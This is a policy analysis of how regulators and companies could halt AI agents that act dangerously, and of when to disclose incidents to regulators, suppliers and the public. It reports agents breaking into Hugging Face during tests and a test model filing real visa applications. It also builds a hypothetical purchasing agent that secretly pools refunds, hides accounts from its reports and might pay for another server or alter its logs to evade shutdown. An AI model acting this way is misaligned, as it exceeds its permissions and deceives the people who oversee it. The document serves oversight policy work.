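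A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no test for restarting the system. In the UK's system for suspicious payments, by contrast, the bank may go ahead if the authorities don't answer in time. Stopping by default is safer when an agent is dangerous, but a mistaken order could last until a court lifts it.

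A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue from the technology for a company that only just qualifies, but a fifth of daily revenue for one earning $36.5 billion a year. Enforcement may also have a large gap, because a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose shutdown mechanism fails during an emergency might therefore escape a penalty.

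The bill would probably not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It covers only incidents outside structured testing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. This is a serious omission, since most of the known cases of agents entering outsiders' systems began in laboratories. An exception for tests makes sense while the agent stays inside the test, but an agent that gets out is just as dangerous to outsiders as any other.

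Lieu said in August that the bill needed to pass in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It had not become law when Perez completed his survey on 4 October, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework for AI.

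### California's proposed emergency order

California may act before Congress does. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a state report of 16 November recommends letting officials halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger has passed. The developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction, but the order would stay in force until the court ruled. The state's emergency services office would investigate afterwards. Jefferson Public Radio describes the power as a backstop for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

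These are recommendations, and the state can't issue such an order until the legislature passes a law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every version of it they controlled. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

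California's proposal would allow an order in response to an anticipated threat, whereas under the federal bill Homeland Security could issue one only after deciding that an incident had occurred. Acting earlier matters if the agent may be about to copy itself. California's proposal also has a clear rule for ending the order, which the federal bill lacks.

"Compelling evidence" may be too demanding a standard for the milder measures, though. Suppose a model threatens $1 billion of harm, and shutting it down needlessly would cost its many users $100 million. If p is the probability that the threat is real, a shutdown is worthwhile when p × $1 billion exceeds (1 − p) × $100 million, or when p is above about 0.09. If officials could remove the same threat by suspending one customer's account, and a needless suspension would cost $100,000, suspension would be worthwhile when p is above about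 0.0001, or one chance in 10,000. Both proposals match the severity of the measure to the danger, but neither clearly lowers the standard of proof for a milder measure.

### The White House accord and the October guidance

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise that six companies made at the White House on 29 September, recommends internal controls, an internal team, a board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator. Perez found nothing in it about halting an AI system.

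The federal guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published on 16 October is more useful in practice. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review notes that operators can apply them too. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implied limits. Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

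When such an incident occurs, the company should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials they reached. It should keep the model's weights and logs, and have people verify the main facts. The Vanguard USA adds that companies should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. Training, testing or deployment should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

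The rules for restarting are more detailed than those in any other text here. Before running agents again, a company should rebuild compromised systems from verified copies, check that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should also document the decision to restart and the remaining risk it accepts. These checks might have slowed OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July. But a replay tests only known routes, and the agents soon found a new one.

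The guidance leaves the decision with the company that runs the agent, and no regulator can enforce the guidance. The law firm expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, so ignoring it could still be expensive in court.

### The texts compared

The first table gives the status of each power or proposal in December 2026 and who would decide.

| Text | Status | Who decides | What permits a stop |
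|---|---|---|---|
| EU, operator's duty to suspend | Deferred to December 2027 or August 2028 | Operator | Reason to consider that a high-risk system presents a risk |
| EU, provider's corrective action | Deferred to December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider | Reason to consider that the system breaks the Act |
| EU, national authorities' orders | In force, with few duties to enforce yet | National authority | A finding that a risky system breaks the Act |
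| EU, general-purpose models | In force since August 2026 | European Commission | The Commission's judgement that a measure is necessary |
| US export-control directive | Used in June 2026, since lifted | Commerce Department | National security, with no published finding |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that a covered incident has occurred |
| California's emergency order | Proposed, with no power in law yet | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control |
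| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Voluntary | The company running the agent | Significant uninstructed actions, or failure of a monitor |

The second table compares what happens once somebody decides to act. A dash means that the text sets no rule of its own.

| Text | Time allowed | Mildest measure | Review | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, operator's duty to suspend | — | Suspending its own use | — | — |
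| EU, provider's corrective action | Immediate | Correcting the fault | — | — |
| EU, national authorities' orders | At most 15 working days | Bringing the system into line with the Act | European Commission can review the national measure | — |
| EU, general-purpose models | — | Restricting the model's availability | EU courts | — |
| US export-control directive | Reportedly 90 minutes | Barring foreign nationals | None published | In stages, after a fix |
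| AI Kill Switch Act | As soon as practicable | Any proportionate step, such as suspending one account | Secretary, then appeals court | — |
| California's emergency order | Immediate | The least restrictive that works | Courts | When the imminent danger has passed |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Automatic for affected runs | Blocking or containing an agent's activity | Outside auditors, if invited | After checks and leaders' approval |

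### Whether any text reaches an agent that only gathers assets

The purchasing agent holds $40,000 without authorisation, and nobody has shown that it harmed anyone. The October guidance is the text most likely to apply, because moving supplier refunds into secret accounts looks like a series of unauthorised financial transactions. But the guidance defines "uninstructed" to exclude anything the agent did because an attacker told it to. If an outsider hijacked the agent through a supplier's message, this would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The accountant can't yet tell whether that happened, so the manufacturer should follow the same steps either way.

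The AI Kill Switch Act could also apply, despite its high thresholds for death and damage. The agent would be pursuing an unintended goal if it was building a reserve to keep itself running or working for a hijacker. Leaving the accounts out of its weekly reports might count as hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism. If it was only trying to pay suppliers early, it was pursuing a goal the manufacturer intended. Homeland Security would have to decide which explanation was right before issuing an order, although the accountant is better placed to judge.

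The order would then go to the developer, because the manufacturer doesn't sell AI. The developer could suspend the manufacturer's access to the model, which would leave the agent's program unable to generate new actions. The money would stay in the three accounts, and any payment the program had already requested might still go through. If the agent ran on a model whose weights anyone can download, the developer might have no access to suspend.

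California's proposal would be harder to apply. Existing state law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage, and it would take 25,000 agents like this one to hold $1 billion. A developer that found thousands of copies of its model opening accounts at once might have reason for alarm, and "a serious risk of losing human control" could cover that even if the accounts held less than $1 billion in total. What the phrase covers will depend on the bill.

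It is therefore easier to hold an agent's assets under payments law than to act against the agent under AI law. A payment company can hold suspicious money without knowing that an AI system is involved, whereas every AI law or bill requires a risky use, a serious incident or an official's judgement about what the system is trying to do.

### What regulators are missing

Regulators have no sales to protect, but they see little of an agent directly. Perez found that almost every text relies on the AI company to know whether something is wrong. Laws in California and New York require developers to report certain dangerous incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but they don't give the offices that receive the reports power to halt the model. Outsiders are in a weaker position. In the EU, for example, a supplier cheated by a high-risk system may complain to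 the authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

Aviation regulators also depend on what manufacturers tell them. They can check it against compulsory fault reports and the findings of airlines' engineers and independent accident investigators, but AI operators can't inspect the models they use. Perez adds that banks and hospitals often encounter harm from an AI system before its provider does, yet EU law gives them no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere. A public authority that collected warnings from them could partly make up for being unable to observe AI systems directly.

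Officials with authority over AI will also face political pressure to intervene or to hold back. The reasons for the June directive are unpublished, so a political motive cannot be ruled out. Newsom presented California's recommendations as an answer to Trump's inaction, and Jefferson Public Radio notes that he is widely expected to run for president. An official in that position could gain from a dramatic shutdown, while one whose government has promised to leave the industry alone could gain from ignoring a warning. Published reasons and a quick appeal to a court limit both risks, which is why the federal bill's lack of an expiry date matters.

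An authority acts slowly when it must investigate first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained broad access within hours, but EU law allows a company up to fifteen working days to correct its system. Only an emergency power would have been fast enough, and the authority would have had to know about the attack to use it.

Regulators in some other fields can order companies to stop an activity. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes, and California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021. Companies in both industries need permission to operate, and the regulator can withdraw it. A manufacturer needs no permit to run an AI purchasing agent, and an agency that wanted to stop the agent would first have to find it.

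### Whether the missing piece is law or technology

Perez also examined about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI, using two language models to classify them independently. He kept 1,213, and in 972 of those nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In the other 241, companies most often withdrew the system themselves (76 cases). Public agencies ordered it stopped in 58 cases and courts in 41, while built-in technical switches stopped it in only 32.

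Perez judged that a stop had been possible in 632 of the cases without one, but that something needed for it was missing. Of these, 506 lacked legal authority, which seems to favour giving regulators more power. Among agents acting with little supervision, however, 30 cases lacked the technical means and only 5 lacked the authority.

This reversal is a useful warning, but it is weak evidence about agents with wallets. Of the 30 technical cases, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents. The two language models agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible, and Perez calls autonomy one of the least reliable classifications. The incident reports leave out harm that somebody quietly prevented, so they probably make stopping look rarer than it is.

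### Spreading the power to stop

Perez concludes that no single kill switch can be enough for agents. He identifies six places where an agent can be halted, from the model down to the power supply, and wants the law to require whoever controls each one to keep a working means of stopping the agent there. A public authority would have an emergency power over the servers, processors and electricity, which no law in force now covers. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need. He also wants backup channels and plans for repairing the damage, because he expects some attempts to stop an agent to fail.

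Perez's scheme is more realistic than an order to the developer alone, particularly for an agent that can move between servers. It need not lead to as many wrongful stops as giving five parties independent authority would. The company able to stop the agent can be different from the authority that may order the stop, so a cloud provider could maintain a switch that it uses only on instruction. The provider must then verify that each instruction is genuine, or an attacker could shut down a factory by impersonating a regulator.

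Coordination would be difficult because firms involved in the same AI agent have no general duty to help one another stop it. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, but a participant recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything because they would have quit. The EU AI Act requires the suppliers of a high-risk system's parts to agree in writing with its provider on how they will help it comply, and adding a duty to help with an emergency stop would be a modest change.

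Perez discusses a more radical idea, in which processors would keep working only if somebody regularly renewed their authorisation. Stopping would then be the default, as it is in the annual review of medical research. The idea would be hard to apply to one suspicious agent, though, because the same processors may be serving thousands of customers. Who renewed the authorisation, and on what evidence, would also matter.

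Perez's six places don't include the accounts where an agent keeps its money, although he says the list is not exhaustive. For the purchasing agent, a stop order would need to go to the payment company and the stablecoin issuer as well as the manufacturer, the developer and the cloud provider. None of the laws or bills Perez examined specifies the sequence in which to apply several measures. Here, freezing the accounts should come first, because an agent that still has money when its server shuts down may already have paid for another server.

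## Whether outside parties must be told while observation continues

When the payment company freezes the purchasing agent's account, its staff know that something may be wrong, but the suppliers who take orders from the same agent don't. Telling them is a separate task from stopping the agent. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority and incident response as containing and repairing the damage. It warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. For example, a supplier could still ship goods on a fraudulent order after a regulator has received a complete report.

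### What each recipient could do with a warning

Of those who might be notified, only the people and firms directly affected can protect themselves without waiting for someone else to act. For example, a supplier that knows the agent has been flagged can call the manufacturer before shipping an order or accepting new bank details.

The operator can do the most to limit the agent, and in the invented case the operator's own accountant found the account. An outsider who notices first has trouble knowing whom to call, as Hugging Face did in July.

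Financial institutions can act on a warning only if it identifies the accounts the agent controls, so the payment company and the stablecoin issuer need account numbers and a wallet address more than an explanation.

A regulator without the power to order a stop can do little with a single report, but it can compare reports. One agent that pools supplier refunds may be an isolated case. If 20 manufacturers report the same behaviour in the same week, and their agents all run on the same model, the cause is probably a fault in the model or an attacker with a method that works.

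The public can't do anything about this agent. Public notice lets other companies search their own records, which is how Anthropic found its break-ins, and lets customers judge how the company behaved, but neither is usually urgent.

### Reporting deadlines and what starts them

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, mainly binds large developers of the most advanced models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. In November 2026, the governor's panel recommended cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, Jefferson Public Radio reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has separate deadlines for high-risk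 systems and, in the voluntary code of practice, for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering a critical safety incident |
| California panel's recommendation | The same | 48 hours | No bill yet |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer to the state | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred |
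| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, or in some cases the operator, becoming aware of a serious incident |
| EU code of practice | Developer that signed to the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware that its model was involved |

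SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for telling the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's deadlines for high-risk systems will matter little until the postponed high-risk rules take effect.

A flag alone doesn't start any of these deadlines. Most of California's incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some of them to incidents that "actually result in harm". The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The purchasing agent's case doesn't fit this exception, because the agent left the three accounts out of its reports to the manufacturer, which isn't its developer, and $40,000 is too small to count as a catastrophe.

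An earlier version of New York's bill went further and would have required companies to report hacking that had only the potential for serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The governor signed the Act on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Even the attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, according to state officials cited in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, and Mission Local reports that it has since called for California's SB 53 to be strengthened. GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. A near-miss rule might cover an agent that had opened secret accounts but not yet spent anything, depending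 on how legislators defined a near miss.

Two of the duties described earlier do begin with suspicion. Under the AI Act, operators will have to report a risky system, but that duty wouldn't cover a purchasing agent even once it takes effect. US financial institutions must report suspicious payments. In the purchasing-agent case, the payment company knows the least about the agent, yet it is the only firm likely to have a legal duty to tell an authority about a mere suspicion.

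Every deadline in the table also depends on the company finding out, so a shorter deadline would not make detection any earlier. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the false tip. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police, which would have met a 15-day deadline but not a 48-hour one.

NIST cautions in its slides against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. That is a reasonable objection to a 48-hour deadline if the first report must explain what happened. The EU code avoids this problem with a brief initial report, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company can report within two days that it has lost track of an agent, even if it needs two months to learn why.

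These rules leave out most of the companies that use agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many of them designed for finance and business operations. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Leading developers might not see such a worm, and so could not report it. Matias and Zhang want an independent reporting system for these cases, which a cheated supplier could also use.

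### The October 2026 demand for immediate disclosure

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form. The department processed none of the applications.

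The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had announced on 4 October, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, in which the task force called notification "not optional" and asked Anthropic to be transparent immediately with the organisations involved and the public. This goes further than the state and EU deadlines, which require a report only to an authority.

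The demand is genuine, but there is no sign that it is legally binding. The statement cites no statute, defines no incident and names no penalty. STL.News (2026) notes that Trump's announcement gave the task force no broad enforcement or regulatory powers. The task force's later conduct doesn't support TRT Haber's claim that the demand began mandatory accountability. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications on 17 October as a reason for considering mandatory reporting. The task force would not have needed to consider this if reporting were already mandatory.

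Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of designing the reporting process, was still working on national standards on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had announced no mandatory requirements by then. In December, the task force and the companies that signed the White House accord agreed on dates for hiring auditors and introducing internal controls, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists no deadline for reporting incidents. According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October with 120 days to make recommendations, so a firmer rule could follow in 2027.

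A developer would still be unwise to ignore the demand. The same government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June without publishing a legal basis. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which has its own enforcement powers, also helps lead the task force. But the demand changes nothing for the manufacturer, because it was addressed to AI companies and prompted by actions that had already reached outsiders.

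### The case for silence

The agent handles the manufacturer's correspondence, so a supplier's reply to a warning may arrive in an inbox that the agent reads. Phoning the supplier is safer, but the supplier may then write to ask for proof of payment, or suddenly stop accepting orders. An agent that worked out why could exchange its stablecoin for bitcoin or alter its logs. Bans on tipping off bank customers are meant to prevent the same kind of reaction.

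A false alarm also hurts people who did nothing wrong. When the probability p that the agent is harmful is 0.12, a warning about it is mistaken 88 times out of 100. Suppliers who hear that the manufacturer has lost control of its purchasing may demand cash in advance. Some will go on doing so after the manufacturer clears the agent, which makes a warning harder to reverse than a freeze.

### The case for notice

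The suppliers, like the people Fast and Furious endangered, never agreed to take the risk. If they knew of it, they might accept it in return for a guarantee of payment, or might refuse, but they can't make that choice if nobody tells them.

Whether the suppliers are told also affects how long the manufacturer keeps watching. In the earlier example, the manufacturer paid only 30% of the harm and gained $4,000 a day from the agent's haggling, so it kept watching until p reached 0.67. Suppose the suppliers learn of the flag and insist that the manufacturer cover all their losses. It then weighs the same $10,000 of daily benefit against $50,000 of harm, and its stopping point falls to 0.20. If the suppliers also refuse to bargain with the agent, the manufacturer loses the $4,000 and its stopping point falls to 0.12, the level at which someone who bore all the harm would stop. Informing the people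 at risk can therefore correct the manufacturer's incentives without a regulator taking over the decision.

A calculation like the stopping rule can help to decide when a warning is worthwhile. Let L be the loss it would prevent if the agent is harmful, C the damage it would do if the agent is harmless, and V the value of any evidence it would destroy. The warning does more good than harm if

p · L > (1 − p) · C + V

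or, rearranged, if p is above (C + V) / (L + C).

Suppose a full explanation to the suppliers would prevent $30,000 of loss if the suspicion is correct, do $20,000 of damage if it is a false alarm, and destroy a day's evidence worth $6,000 in either case. The explanation is worth giving once p, the probability that the suspicion is correct, exceeds 26,000 / 50,000 = 0.52. Now suppose the manufacturer only asks its suppliers to telephone before shipping any large order or accepting new bank details. Companies routinely make this request to prevent invoice fraud, so it reveals little. If it would prevent $20,000 of loss, waste $500 of time in a false alarm and destroy no evidence, it is worth making once p exceeds 500 / 20,500, or about 0.024.

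The figures are invented, but the gap between 0.52 and 0.024 is wide enough that large changes to them would not close it. A warning often need not reveal the suspicion, though much of the argument over notice and silence assumes that it must. The routine request is still less respectful to the suppliers than disclosing the suspicion, because they don't learn enough to refuse the risk or ask for compensation.

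### How researchers disclose software flaws

People who find flaws in other companies' software have faced this dilemma for decades. If they publish at once, attackers can use the flaw before anyone fixes it, but if they tell only the company, it may do nothing while its customers remain exposed.

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the company privately and sets a deadline, then publishes after the deadline whether or not a fix is ready. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Since 2025, Project Zero has also made an announcement within about a week of reporting a flaw, naming the company and product but withholding the technical details. This lets customers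 know that a problem exists without giving attackers much they can use.

Governments want AI companies to share information about flaws more widely. In July 2026, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would exchange this information, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

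The disclosure deadline works because whoever finds the problem controls it and the company can't extend it alone. With a suspicious agent, the operator is often both the finder and the company with the problem, so it can decide whether anyone else hears about it. Someone outside therefore has to control the deadline, which is a better reason to tell a regulator on the first day than any action the regulator is likely to take that day.

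The usual periods are also far too long for a flagged agent. A software flaw may lie unused for months, but the agent is already running, and even a seven-day period would not have helped against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The facts are also less certain, because other engineers can usually reproduce a flaw, whereas three unexplained accounts may turn out to be the result of poor bookkeeping. Automatic publication could lead to a false accusation against a company, so a public report on a flagged agent should normally wait until somebody knows what happened.

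### A split rule for the purchasing agent

One way to combine these ideas is to tell a regulator in confidence at once, affected parties when a loss becomes likely, and the public afterwards.

That afternoon the manufacturer would tell the regulator what it had found, which accounts it had asked others to freeze and when observation would end. In practice, it would struggle to find the right office. California must accept reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public, but this case isn't one. An agency that invited a report of every flag could also end up like FinCEN, which receives millions of suspicious activity reports a year. A short standard form and a search for matching cases would be more realistic than a promise to investigate every report.

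Companies may hesitate to report if they expect to be punished for it. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents, Jefferson Public Radio reports. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early and candid reports. The federal task force has taken a similar approach. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg, officials urged agencies in November to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months. Such protection should cover the act of reporting but still let the suppliers claim their losses. If it also cancelled those claims, the manufacturer would bear less of the harm and have reason to keep observing for longer.

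The second stage depends on what "likely" means. If it means more likely than not, the manufacturer tells the suppliers nothing until p reaches 0.5, although the request to telephone was worth making at 0.024. The manufacturer should make that request on Monday. It could then give the full explanation after a specific event, such as an order that no employee approved or a change to a supplier's bank details. The manufacturer has an interest in deciding that a loss is still unlikely, so the regulator should be able to warn the suppliers itself if the manufacturer hasn't done so within a day of such an event.

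If the agent was only collecting discounts, the manufacturer might be able to confirm that from its records by Thursday. The suppliers would have made a few extra phone calls, and the regulator would close a confidential file. If the agent was building a reserve, it might try to spend its cloud credit on Tuesday, which would end observation under the manufacturer's own conditions. The suppliers could then be told everything, since disclosure would put little evidence at risk.

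Warning suppliers is harder if the agent has been hijacked. If the hijacker's instructions came in a supplier's message, the hijacker may work for that supplier or be reading its email, and would then see a warning sent to every supplier. The manufacturer would therefore have to stop the agent before explaining anything to suppliers.

The same conclusion holds even without a hijacker. Someone who bore all the harm would stop unrestricted observation at 0.12, well below the 0.52 at which a full explanation becomes worthwhile. An operator that thinks the danger is great enough to justify alarming its suppliers should usually have stopped the agent already. Notice during observation will therefore mostly consist of the confidential report and the routine precaution.

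For the third stage, the manufacturer could publish an account within about a month after observation ends, and the regulator could publish it without names if the agent proved harmless. California will have a limited version of this starting in 2027, when its emergency services office must publish anonymized yearly summaries of critical safety incidents.

### Where the rule conflicts with bank secrecy

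The payment company could obey the split rule only in part. If it has filed a suspicious activity report, US secrecy rules let it disclose the report only to FinCEN, law enforcement and the agencies that supervise its money-laundering controls, which would not normally include a new AI regulator. The company could tell the AI regulator about the underlying payments, but the regulator might not learn that another part of the government already had the case.

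The payment company could do even less for the suppliers. Calling them about a customer's account would probably breach its ordinary duty of confidentiality, and the call might implicitly reveal the report. The report would have to stay secret after the case ended, so the public account would have to omit it, even if the report explained why the company froze the money on Tuesday instead of Monday.

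The manufacturer is better placed to warn the suppliers, because it has filed no such report and can speak from its own records. When it does, it should not repeat anything the payment company has hinted about an investigation. If it knows the police are involved, it should speak to them before giving the suppliers the full explanation, because in the UK a disclosure likely to harm a money-laundering investigation can be an offence even for people outside the financial industry. The request to telephone before shipping a large order can go out at once, because it doesn't mention an investigation.

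Legislators could add an AI regulator to the list of agencies entitled to see suspicious activity reports. New York is already closer to this arrangement because its AI oversight office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and cryptocurrency firms. Federal secrecy rules would still limit what the department's bank examiners could tell the AI office.
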